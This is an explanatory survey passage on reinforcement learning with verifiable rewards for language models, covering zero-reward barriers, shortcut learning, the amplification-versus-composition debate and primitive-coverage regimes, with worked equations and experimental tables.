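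The 50-step task shows the same effect. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.8 and every step is checked, it needs on average 1.25 tries per step, or about 63 in all. If only the final result is checked, it needs about 70,000 complete solutions on average. But the proof assumes a checker that is never wrong, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn one efficiently.

They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base version on MATH-500, taking 64 samples per problem. The post-trained model had the higher quantile over most of the range of $\varepsilon$, but below a certain $\varepsilon$ both were at zero. This fits the theory but is a weak test of it. A problem with 64 failures in a row could still have a success rate of a few percent, so training may still work on some of the problems that scored zero.

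### From linear models to large ones

These theorems can't determine where the threshold lies for a particular large model, because they give rates of growth with unspecified constants and their lower bounds describe the worst case. Such a lower bound proves that there is some task on which every algorithm fails, but not that competition mathematics or programming is such a task.

The fixed features are probably the most important simplification. In a real network, training changes the internal features as well as the last layer, so training on problems the model can solve may improve its chances on ones it has never solved. A prompt could then enter the effective support before the model has sampled any success on it. The linear models can also generalize between prompts, but this doesn't help enough on the worst-case tasks.

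Assuming that only one response is correct also often makes the problem look harder than it is. A mathematics problem may have thousands of acceptable solutions, differing in wording or method, and their probabilities add up. If a thousand solutions each have a probability of one in ten million, the model succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts. Chen and colleagues point out that when only the final answer counts, it's enough for the model to cover that answer, whatever reasoning comes before it. A model can therefore have poor coverage of the solutions in its training data and still do well.

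None of this affects the formula $1-(1-p)^G$, which requires only that the attempts be independent. It holds for any model at a given moment, but it doesn't predict how $p$ will change during training.

### Rare worked solutions in the training data

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) suppose that a base model's small chance of success comes from a few good worked solutions scattered through the pretraining data. They test this on a task where they control exactly how many such solutions the data contains.

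The task is *parity*, where the input is a string of $d$ bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. A fraction $p_{\text{cot}}$ of the training examples are long, giving the running product after each bit and ending with the answer. The rest give only the answer. Parity is extremely hard for neural networks to learn from answers alone, because changing any one bit flips the result and knowing only some of the bits doesn't help predict it. With the running products written out, the task is easy because each step is a single multiplication.

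Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on such mixtures. The models learned only the long form but kept producing both forms in the proportions of the training data. A model trained with a quarter long examples wrote a correct long answer a quarter of the time and otherwise guessed. Its accuracy under ordinary sampling was therefore $(1 + p_{\text{cot}})/2$, or 62.5 percent.

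With *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable next token, accuracy was by contrast perfect when more than about a third of the examples were in long form. Below that share, it stayed at 50 percent, no better than guessing, even after 12.8 million training sequences.

The figure of one third follows from the first two tokens. Write $p$ for $p_{\text{cot}}$. A long answer always starts with the first input bit. A short answer consists of the parity, which matches the first bit half the time. So the first bit is the likelier opening token, with probability $p + (1-p)/2$, and a greedy model writes it. At the second token the model either continues, as the long answers do, or stops, as the short ones do. Among examples that open with the first bit, long answers have weight $p$ and short ones $(1-p)/2$. The model continues only if

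$$p > \frac{1-p}{2}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{1}{3}$$

This threshold applies to greedy accuracy after pretraining, and reinforcement learning can still improve models below it. With $d$ = 50 and a quarter of the examples long, below the threshold of one third, a short period of reinforcement learning raised the models' greedy accuracy from 50 to 100 percent. Over the same period, their answers grew from one token to 50.

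The reason is clearest for *STaR*, which keeps only the correct attempts for training. Suppose the model writes a long answer with probability $p$. Long answers are all correct and survive the filter. Short answers are guesses and only half survive. The odds of a long answer among the survivors are

$$\frac{p}{(1-p)/2} = 2 \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is twice what they were. If the model then reproduces these proportions, as it did in pretraining, each round of filtering doubles the odds. Starting from 1 percent:

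| Round | Odds of a long answer | Share of long answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2 : 99 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4 : 99 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 8 : 99 | 7.5% |
| 4 | 16 : 99 | 13.9% |
| 5 | 32 : 99 | 24.4% |
| 6 | 64 : 99 | 39.3% |

After the sixth round the share was above one third, and greedy accuracy jumped from chance to perfect. The underlying change was steady, with accuracy under ordinary sampling rising only from 50.5 to about 70 percent over the same six rounds.

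Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this for a chain of linear models, with a verifier that checks the whole written solution. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the rarity of long examples, so a starting share of one in a million would need 19 rounds. But each round has to include some long answers. In the experiments, a round of STaR used 3,200 samples, which would include about 32 long answers at a share of 1 percent. At one in a million, only about one round in 300 would include any. In the theorem, the size of a round therefore grows as long examples get rarer, so each round still needs many samples, for the reason given at the start of this section.

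The doubling also depends on long answers being right and short ones being guesses. If long answers are correct with probability $c$ and short ones with probability $s$, filtering multiplies the odds of a long answer by $c/s$. When the model hasn't yet learned to carry out the long form, the last bit of a long answer is also a guess, so $c$ is close to one half and filtering favors neither form.

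That fits what happened when reinforcement learning began too early. When 5 percent of the pretraining examples were long, none of the three algorithms tested worked reliably after 20,000 steps of pretraining. After 50,000 steps, all three succeeded more often at ordinary sampling temperatures. With 10 percent long examples, 20,000 steps were enough in most settings. At 256 sequences per step, pretraining had included about 256,000 long examples in the unreliable case, and about 640,000 and 512,000 in the two more successful ones. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that success depended on practice with the long form. The ratio $c/s$ doesn't fully explain the results, however, because in some of the failed runs the answers grew longer without becoming reliably correct.

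Tsilivis and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models to multiply, using a similar mixture in which the long examples wrote out the schoolbook method. When the numbers had five digits and a quarter of the examples were long, greedy accuracy was near zero after pretraining, but reinforcement learning raised it rapidly once the model had begun to learn the long form. When the numbers had seven digits and a tenth of the examples were long, none of three runs learned the long form in pretraining, and reinforcement learning also failed. A guess at the product of two seven-digit numbers is right about once in $10^{14}$ attempts, so this model had almost no chance of earning a reward by guessing.

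Results with pretrained Llama models were more encouraging but harder to interpret. A 3-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on grade-school problems, only 5 percent of which included reasoning. Under reinforcement learning, it quickly caught up with the best version fine-tuned on full reasoning, even when starting from the first fine-tuning checkpoint. It then kept improving, and its solutions differed from those in the fine-tuning data, so it was probably also drawing on its pretraining. Nobody knows how many useful worked solutions the pretraining data contained. The theory also assumes flawless demonstrations of the same task that reinforcement learning will later train. Tsilivis and colleagues leave noisy demonstrations and mismatched tasks to future work.

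The early failures on parity differ from the one on multiplication because the models that started too early on parity still got plenty of reward. A parity guess is right half the time, so when the verifier checks only the final bit, about seven in eight groups of four guesses contain both successes and failures. These models failed because they produced too little correct reasoning for the reward to reinforce.

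## Rewards that teach the wrong method

A weak model may earn plenty of reward from a shortcut that works some of the time, and less from the right method because it can't yet complete that method. Training on its successes then makes the shortcut more common. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) work out when this happens in a simplified model of RLVR.

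### The task-advantage ratio

In the simplified model, a solution is a chain of $S$ steps. At each step the language model picks one of a fixed set of skills, and that skill determines the next token. The language model already learned the skills in pretraining, so it only has to learn which one to use at each step. Training uses only the successful attempts.

The *task-advantage ratio* ("task" here means a skill) compares attempts that use a given skill at a given step with attempts that use something else there:

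$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{skill chosen})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{skill not chosen})}$$

If 30 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second succeed, the ratio of their success rates is 1.5. By Bayes' rule, keeping only the successes multiplies the odds of the skill by this ratio, $\rho$. The factor $c/s$ in the earlier parity experiments is the same kind of ratio, for the choice between a long answer and a short one.

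A language model gives each possible token a raw score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores to probabilities. Barzilai and colleagues prove that one update changes the logit of the skill's token, on average, by exactly

$$\eta\gamma^2 \; P(A \mid V=1)\,\bigl(1-P(A)\bigr)\left(1-\frac{1}{\rho}\right)$$

Here $A$ means the model picks the skill at that step, $V=1$ means the attempt succeeds, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma$ is a constant for how strongly a skill favors its token. The last factor sets the direction, since it is positive when $\rho$ is above 1 and negative when $\rho$ is below 1. The other factors set the speed, which is close to zero for a skill the model almost always or almost never picks.

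The formula simplifies to $\eta\gamma^2\,[P(A \mid V=1) - P(A)]$, where the bracketed term is the skill's share of successes minus its share of all attempts. A skill that appears in 30 percent of attempts but only 27 percent of successes becomes less likely, even if it is the right one.

### A threshold at one third

Barzilai and colleagues give a tiny problem in which this happens. The prompt is the digit 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits, each 1 or 2. The verifier accepts 1-1-1, 2-1-1 and 1-2-2. The right method is to write 1 twice, which always succeeds. Writing 2 twice succeeds only if the prompt was 1, and writing one of each always fails. At each step, the base model writes 1 with probability $p$, whatever the prompt.

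Consider the first step. If the model writes 1, it succeeds only by writing 1 again, which has probability $p$. If it writes 2, it has to write 2 again, with probability $1-p$, and the prompt has to be 1, with probability one half. The ratio for the right choice is therefore

$$\rho = \frac{p}{(1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1-p}$$

This is above 1 only if $p > (1-p)/2$, which means $p > 1/3$. The second step gives the same result.

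Above one third, each update raises $p$ at both steps, which raises the ratio further. The model ends up always writing 1. Below one third, $p$ falls toward zero, and the model ends up writing 2 twice and succeeding half the time. Barzilai and colleagues prove this for any learning rate in the limit of very large batches, and their simulations with batches of 256 show the same threshold.

The success rate before training is $p^2 + (1-p)^2/2$, where the first term comes from the right method and the second from the wrong one:

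| | $p$ = 0.1 | $p$ = 0.3 | $p$ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success by the right method | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Success by the wrong method | 0.405 | 0.245 | 0.18 |
| Starting success rate | 0.415 | 0.335 | 0.34 |
| Task-advantage ratio of the right choice | 0.22 | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Success rate after training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The models with $p$ = 0.3 and $p$ = 0.4 start with pass rates half a percentage point apart, but training takes the first to 50 percent and the second to 100. The pass rate is lowest at exactly $p$ = 1/3, and training raises it by moving $p$ away from that value, down for the first model and up for the second. The initial pass rate can therefore rank models in the wrong order. The model with $p$ = 0.1 starts well ahead of both but, like the first, only reaches 50 percent.

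Splitting the results by prompt would reveal more. When the prompt is 2, only the right method works, and the success rate is 9 percent at $p$ = 0.3 and 16 percent at $p$ = 0.4. Someone who didn't know the problem's structure still couldn't tell from these rates that the threshold lay between those two values of $p$.

More sampling helps with a zero-reward barrier, but when the reward teaches the wrong method, a larger batch only makes it more certain that the weak model will move in the wrong direction.

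### When correct steps help

Barzilai and colleagues also prove that training finds the right method if the correct skill has a clear advantage at every step. The correct skill's ratio must be at least $1+\alpha$, for some positive $\alpha$, and every other skill's ratio must be below 1. This has to hold for the base model and for any model at least as likely to make each correct choice. With a suitable learning rate and batch size, the success rate then reaches at least $1-\varepsilon$, with high probability, after a number of updates

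$$T = \left\lceil C\left(1+\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)\frac{S^2 \log(S/m)}{m^2} \right\rceil, \qquad m = \min(\varepsilon, p_0)$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $p_0$ is the base model's probability of making the correct choice at its weakest step. Doubling the length of the solution requires a little over four times as many updates. Halving an already small advantage roughly doubles the number of updates required.

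A task meets the condition if each wrong choice multiplies the chance of success by some factor $\lambda$ below 1. The ratio for a correct choice is then $1/\lambda$, however long the solution is. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, the ratio is 1.25 at every step.

Parity is very different when the model has to discover which bits count. The model scans $d$ random bits, and at each one it either multiplies the bit into a running product or ignores it. The correct answer is the product of a hidden subset of the bits. Any wrong set of choices gives the right answer half the time, so a correct choice at one step helps only if the other $d-1$ choices are all correct too. For a base model that chooses at random, this has probability $2^{-(d-1)}$, so

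$$\rho = \frac{\tfrac12\left(1+2^{-(d-1)}\right)}{\tfrac12} = 1+2^{-(d-1)}$$

With 10 bits, a correct choice raises the success rate from 50 to about 50.1 percent. With 50 bits, $\alpha$ is about $2 \times 10^{-15}$. The reward still favors the right method, but the difference is far too small to detect. The number of updates in the theorem grows exponentially with $d$.

The theorem counts updates, each based on a batch of successes, but not the failed attempts. Suppose a model picks the correct skill half the time on a 50-step task. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, about one attempt in 194 succeeds. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the ratio rises to 5, a much stronger signal, but only about one attempt in 124 billion succeeds. Successes are more informative but rarer when more mistakes are fatal, so a favorable ratio doesn't remove the zero-reward barrier.

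Barzilai and colleagues argue that the reasoning problems given to language models usually resemble the task with recoverable mistakes, because correct steps tend to help and a model can often reach the answer despite an error. They don't measure the ratio in a real language model and leave open how to measure it.

Rubin and Ringel (2026), in *RLVR landscapes for iterated multiplications can be benign*, found further evidence that parity-like tasks are hard because the search is slow, not because the reward is misleading. In their tasks, the model combines a sequence of symbols one at a time, and only the last token earns a reward. They studied simple policies that look up each output in a table. For one class of these policies, they proved that when inputs are uniformly random and each step has its own table, every starting point has a path to perfect performance that never lowers the reward.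 Training can still stall on long flat stretches of that path. Traps appeared when the policy had to use the same table at every step, or when neighboring inputs were correlated, in which case about 12 percent of starting points led to a trap.

### How much depends on the simplifications

The trap in the two-digit problem depends on the model making the same choice for every prompt. If it could learn a separate rule for each prompt, training would always favor writing 1 after a 2, because nothing else works there, and both methods always work after a 1. A model starting at $p$ = 0.3 would then reach 100 percent. Real models can tell prompts apart, but what they learn on one prompt carries over to others, so this kind of trap seems most plausible when a model can't yet recognize where its shortcut fails.

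The threshold also depends on how much weight each prompt gets in training. Barzilai and colleagues describe a procedure that resamples each prompt until it yields a success, but their proof pools the successes from all prompts, so easier prompts contribute more. If each prompt contributed one success, half the training examples would come from the prompt 2, and all of those would use the right method. At $p$ = 0.3, the right first digit would appear in 58 percent of the examples instead of 27 percent, and the threshold would disappear.

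*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that sampling one success per prompt amounts to maximizing the average logarithm of the success rate, whereas standard reinforcement learning maximizes the average success rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a training method from the logarithmic objective, which gives more weight to rare successes. GRPO falls between the two. Its division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to the prompt with the lower success rate. With very large groups, this lowers the threshold in the two-digit problem from 1/3 to exactly 1/4.

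Training only on successes matters less in the theory than one might expect, because raising the probability of one skill lowers that of the others. It can matter more in practice. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model on symbol-rewriting puzzles. A program could check every step, but the reward depended only on the output format and the final symbol. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts worked faster than GRPO at first but then leveled off, and many of the shortcuts it produced were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues argue that fine-tuning copies whatever a successful attempt contains, including bad steps, while GRPO also makes steps less likely if they are more common in failures on the same prompt. Comparing successes with failures wouldn't help a model far below the threshold in the two-digit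 problem, because its successes contain the right digit less often than its failures do.

The same experiment casts doubt on the assumption that skills are fixed. During GRPO training, the model learned valid compound steps that were absent from its pretraining data. If training can improve or create skills, a method that starts out worse than the alternatives might later outperform them, provided the model hasn't stopped using it by then.

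The theory also leaves out regularization, extra terms in the training objective that restrain how the model changes. A penalty for moving away from the base model would slow the shift toward either method, right or wrong. An *entropy bonus*, which rewards varied choices, could do more because it pushes $p$ toward one half in the two-digit problem. A strong enough bonus would therefore move a weak model past the threshold.

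Rubin and Ringel tried strong entropy bonuses on transformers trained from scratch, using sequences that grew longer as the model improved. With a coefficient of 0.1 or less, every run was still at chance on sequences of eight symbols. At 0.3, five of eight runs on one task and three of eight on another exceeded 95 percent. These bonuses were 10 to 100 times larger than usual, and Rubin and Ringel expect bonuses that large to damage a pretrained model.

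### Flawed successes in language models

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply a similar condition to whole chains of reasoning in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They prove that, with large enough groups, GRPO favors sound reasoning if sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. They acknowledge that this condition can fail when a bias from pretraining happens to produce correct answers. They suggest that such a poor starting point explains the weak results DeepSeek got from pure reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model, but they don't measure it directly.

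When Wen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose steadily. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found less improvement. Before training, 20 to 40 percent of correct answers across three models came with flawed reasoning, such as guesses or skipped steps. During reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the flawed share stayed near 30 percent while accuracy rose, so training apparently strengthened sound and flawed reasoning about equally. When Ding and colleagues scored correct answers with flawed reasoning as failures, the model improved more slowly at first but eventually did better on competition problems. This suggests that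 rewarding such answers helped early in training and held the model back later.

Both groups used other language models to judge the reasoning, and differences between the judges and between the base models may explain some of the disagreement. (When a model grades its own answers, its errors also enter the reward itself.) Neither experiment tested whether the same training leads weaker base models to a worse method and stronger ones to a better one, as in the two-digit problem. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* did find that reinforcement learning sometimes strengthened incorrect moves on hard chess puzzles.

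## Having the component skills without the whole

A model can fail a task because it lacks one of the skills the solution needs, or because it has them all but doesn't combine them. Researchers call these component skills *primitives*. In a word problem, the primitives include adding two numbers and working out what a sentence implies about a quantity.

A verifier that checks only the final answer does not reward component skills on their own. Those skills could still prepare a model for training if reinforcement learning can combine them into solutions the model has never produced. If reinforcement learning can only make existing solutions more common, the model must already produce a complete solution occasionally when training begins.

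### The dispute over amplification

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that RLVR only amplifies abilities the base model already has. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

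On the 2024 AIME competition, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. Over one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. The model became more reliable on many problems but stopped solving some that it had previously solved only rarely.

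A model given hundreds of attempts may get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. Among grade-school word problems with a success rate below 5 percent, the base model solved 25, 24 of them with at least one soundly reasoned solution. Luck therefore explains little of the result, at least on that benchmark. In a conference talk later in 2025, Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern in a preliminary test of Magistral-medium, then a near-frontier reasoning model.

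Amplification is easiest to see in a task with no parts to combine, such as recalling a fact. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions without writing out any reasoning, then tested them on facts that didn't appear in the training questions. On one benchmark, the score of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 30.2 to 46.4 percent. Before training, the models could usually recall the same facts if given 256 attempts.

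The most useful training questions were those the model had failed in all 128 attempts. They made up about 18 percent of the data, but training on them alone gave about 83 percent of the full gain. During training, the model still answered some of them correctly, and the algorithm reinforced those answers. Training brought no meaningful improvement on a much harder benchmark, where the models started at around 4 or 5 percent.

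The opposing evidence comes from tasks that base models seem unable to do at all. *ProRL* (2025) is usually cited here. Abdulsalam and colleagues summarize it as showing that prolonged reinforcement learning made it possible to solve some problems that the base model had failed to solve even with extensive sampling. Their own symbol-rewriting experiment gives a similar result. The harder puzzles were too long to solve one elementary step at a time within the 256-token limit. The pretrained model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such puzzles within 16 attempts.

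However, 60 percent of the training puzzles fit within the limit, and the two hardest levels weren't in the training mixture. The model earned rewards on easier puzzles, learned compound steps, and used them to solve the harder puzzles in fewer steps. So the experiment shows that a model can learn to solve problems far outside its effective support, but not that training can start on such problems.

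### Learning f and g without f(g(x))

A more direct test is to teach a model individual skills but not how to combine them, then see whether it learns to combine them through reinforcement learning. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with 25 functions that transform a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or sorting the characters. They gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16 so that a model couldn't guess from the name what a function did.

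In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used each function's definition to work out its output on sample strings. Yuan and colleagues then removed the definitions and fine-tuned the model on its correct answers, so it had to memorize what each function did. In the second stage, they trained it on nested pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)), using reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. They tested it on combinations of functions that they had kept out of the second stage.

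After training on pairs of nested functions, the model solved 64 percent of new pairs. Its accuracy rose from 5 to about 30 percent on three nested functions and from 1 to about 15 percent on four, although it had never trained on either. When the second stage used only single functions, accuracy reached about 90 percent on those but stayed below 25 percent on pairs and near zero on anything longer. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to pairs also did poorly, reaching 15 percent on pairs and at most 2.6 percent on triples.

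The kinds of errors changed too. Before reinforcement learning, more than half of the responses to triples ignored the nesting, for instance by analyzing only one function. Afterwards none did, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes in carrying out a single function. This is good evidence that the model had learned to combine functions.

Although the first stage contained no pairs, the model could already solve many of them after it given enough attempts, so reinforcement learning had successes to build on. Llama's pretraining would also have included computer code, where nested function calls are common. The result therefore isn't evidence that primitives alone are enough. The extension to longer combinations is more striking. On five nested functions, the trained model's lead over its starting point grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with roughly a thousand.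 Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern.

On single functions and pairs, the lead shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Yuan and colleagues therefore suggest that the amplification studies mostly used problems the base model could already solve with enough attempts, so there was little reason for reinforcement learning to produce new skills. That seems a fair reading, since the same trained model shows both patterns depending on how hard the test is.

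In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report a result that appears to conflict with this one. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to do arithmetic in a system of only eleven numbers, each represented by a made-up symbol. They then applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five problems, in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning improved performance substantially if the fine-tuning had included chains of two problems, but not at all if it had included only separate problems, even though the model had the component skills.

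The difference may come from how sharply each group raised the difficulty. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs that the model could sometimes solve, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight from separate problems to chains of at least three.

As in the early failures on parity, the obstacle was probably that the model produced too few correct chains of reasoning for training to reinforce. Guesses would still have earned plenty of reward. With eleven possible answers, a guess is right about 9 percent of the time, so a group of eight guesses contains at least one success 53 percent of the time.

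Another experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues shows the same thing for whole methods. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, which suits working forward. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits working backward. A model trained only on forward solutions did not develop the backward method during reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on longer problems of the second kind was 10.7 percent before and 11.0 percent after, close to the rate for guessing. A model trained on both methods, assigned to problems at random, learned which to use for each kind, and its overall accuracy rose from 47.0 to 95.7 percent.

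### The edge of competence

Except for the small symbol-rewriting model, the studies so far started from models whose pretraining data nobody had fully examined. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025; a different Yue) removed this uncertainty by training models with 100 million parameters from scratch on synthetic word problems. Each problem comes from a graph in which some quantities depend on others. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty, and the same graph can become a story about a zoo, a school or a film festival. A solution counted as correct only if every required step matched the graph, so a model got no credit for reaching the right answer by luck.

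Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems from one of four difficulty ranges, using about 200,000 samples per run. Whichever range they used, this training improved pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems with 2 to 10 operations, which is the kind of amplification Yue and colleagues described.

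The base model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts. Training on problems in this range raised pass@128 both on them and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. When the training problems had 17 to 20 operations instead, the reward stayed nearly flat.

Zhang and colleagues use the term *edge of competence* for problems that a model usually fails but occasionally solves, which they found the most productive for training. They recommend choosing problems with a low pass@1 but a nonzero pass@k, and measuring again as the model improves, because problems that were too hard will move into this range. In their experiments, training had to start with problems that the model could sometimes solve completely, but it also improved performance on problems that the base model almost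 never solved.

A separate experiment varied how much of the pretraining data came from its hardest level, while keeping the same reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Reinforcement learning helped most when that share was intermediate. With 20 percent hard problems, it raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. Gains were smaller for models pretrained on almost no hard problems, which had too little to build on, and for those pretrained on the most, which had less left to gain.

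They also asked how much a model must see of a new context before reinforcement learning can carry its skills over. In pretraining, the model saw zoo problems of every length up to 20 operations, but only the simplest school problems, with two operations. Reinforcement learning then used both contexts in equal amounts, at all lengths:

| School problems in pretraining | Result of reinforcement learning on school problems |
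|---|---|
| None | No transfer |
| 0.1 percent | No transfer |
| 1 percent | Strong gains, even with 20 operations |
| 10 percent | Strong gains |

One percent of the pretraining data is about 100 million tokens here, and it is not a general minimum. When the school problems in pretraining covered all difficulties instead of only the simplest, 0.1 percent was enough for substantial transfer, even with no school problems in the reinforcement learning data. When pretraining contained only simple school problems, at 1 percent, the reinforcement learning data also had to include enough school problems. Transfer was small when they made up 1 percent of that data and large at 10 percent.

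### Three regimes

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on what the base model can already do, and proposes measuring two things before training. The first, *full-solution support*, is the effective support described earlier, estimated by pass@k with as many attempts as practical. The second, *primitive coverage*, is how well the model performs each step when it doesn't have to decide what comes next.

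To measure coverage, a tester breaks a known solution into steps. For each step, the tester gives the model the correct intermediate state and tells it which operation to perform. If $q_j(x)$ is the probability that the model performs step $j$ of problem $x$ correctly, coverage is

$$\hat{c}(x) = \min_j q_j(x)$$

The formula uses the worst step because a single unreliable one can spoil the whole solution. Together, the two measurements define three regimes:

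| Regime | Primitive coverage | Full-solution support | Expected effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | High | High | Existing solutions become common; pass@1 rises much more than pass@k at large *k* |
| Composition-limited | High | Low | The model may learn to combine its skills, which raises both measures, but only if it samples some successes |
| Acquisition-limited | Low | Low | Training usually fails until something else supplies the missing skills |

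The remaining combination, high support with low coverage, looks contradictory, and Qu treats it as a sign of a measurement problem. The model may be solving the problem by a different route, using a shortcut or a memorized answer, or failing the step-by-step tests for an unrelated reason.

Qu also proposes a test of whether composition is the bottleneck. The tester supplies the first $t$ steps of a correct solution and measures how often the model finishes it. If the model rarely succeeds alone but often succeeds when given the first few steps, it probably has trouble choosing and connecting the steps.

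The boundaries between the regimes are gradual and depend on the algorithm and the number of rollouts, and Qu has no principled rule for setting them. The scheme explains how Yue and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues could both be right, though it fits the second study less well than Qu suggests. Qu places the f(g(x)) experiment in the composition-limited regime, but the model could already solve many of the pairs it trained on, so only the longer combinations clearly belong there.

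### Perfect primitives and no solutions

Qu's own experiment comes closer to testing primitives by themselves. It uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Starting from 48213, F gives 82134 and G gives 78213. Applying F then G gives 12134, while G then F gives 82137, so the order matters. Each problem asks for two to four operations, including both F and G, and the verifier checks every intermediate string as well as the answer.

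Qu fine-tuned three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. One set of checkpoints practiced F alone. Another practiced F and G separately but never together. Qu then gave copies of each 100 or 300 examples of mixed sequences. Before reinforcement learning, every checkpoint made 64 attempts at each of 150 held-out problems. All of them then went through the same 150 updates of GRPO, three times with different random seeds. The table gives pass@1 before and after, in percent:

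| Earlier fine-tuning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 mixed examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

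The models in the fourth row had every primitive. They performed F and G almost perfectly when asked for one at a time, but none of them solved a held-out problem in 9,600 attempts. Both Qwen models still solved none after reinforcement learning.

The formula $p = r^L$ for long tasks can't account for this. A model that performs each operation correctly 99.5 percent of the time should complete a sequence of four about 98 percent of the time. These models must have lacked some further ability, such as continuing after the first operation or keeping track of which one comes next. Fine-tuning on single operations may have taught them to stop after one. Composing operations is evidently a separate skill that tests of single operations don't measure.

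Gemma's rise from zero to 47.6 percent is not an exception, because according to the training logs, the model had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning. If a model can solve 0.3 percent of problems, a random set of 150 will include none of them about 64 percent of the time, so the held-out score of zero is quite compatible with the few successes in the larger training set.

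Qu counted these early successes after seeing the result and gives no matching count for the Qwen models, so the explanation is plausible but not fully tested. Gemma's improvement was also more uneven than the average suggests. Its pass@64 after training was 50.0 percent, barely above its pass@1, so for any given problem and seed, the model must have succeeded either nearly every time or hardly ever. The average isn't enough to tell whether the split was between problems or between seeds.

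The third row fits poorly with the idea that primitives come first. These checkpoints had seen G only inside mixed sequences, and they failed almost completely when asked to perform G alone. Yet they solved a few complete problems, and reinforcement learning raised their accuracy to between 17 and 40 percent. They lacked G as coverage measures it, but they could use it in context. Qu accordingly acknowledges that the experiments don't establish that coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already predicts.

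### Habits as primitives

Some useful skills apply across many tasks. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) identifies four habits that accompany successful self-improvement under reinforcement learning: checking one's work (verification), abandoning an approach that isn't working (backtracking), breaking a problem into smaller ones (subgoal setting), and reasoning back from the desired result (backward chaining).

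Qu reports that models that started without these habits improved less under identical training. That comparison alone is weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways, but Gandhi and colleagues also changed the habits directly. Continued pretraining on text rich in such reasoning turned a model that had leveled off into one that kept improving.

The habits could plausibly lower a threshold by making complete solutions more frequent, as repairing errors did in the earlier 50-step example. Setting subgoals may help with the trouble Qu's models had, since it involves deciding which operations to perform and in what order.

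Reinforcement learning can make such habits more common, but the model may need to show them occasionally first. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the share of forward solutions after training closely followed the share of problems suited to forward solving. The researchers suggest that backtracking could have grown in models such as DeepSeek-R1 for a similar reason, because it suited the training problems. If so, training can't spread a habit that never appears in the model's attempts.

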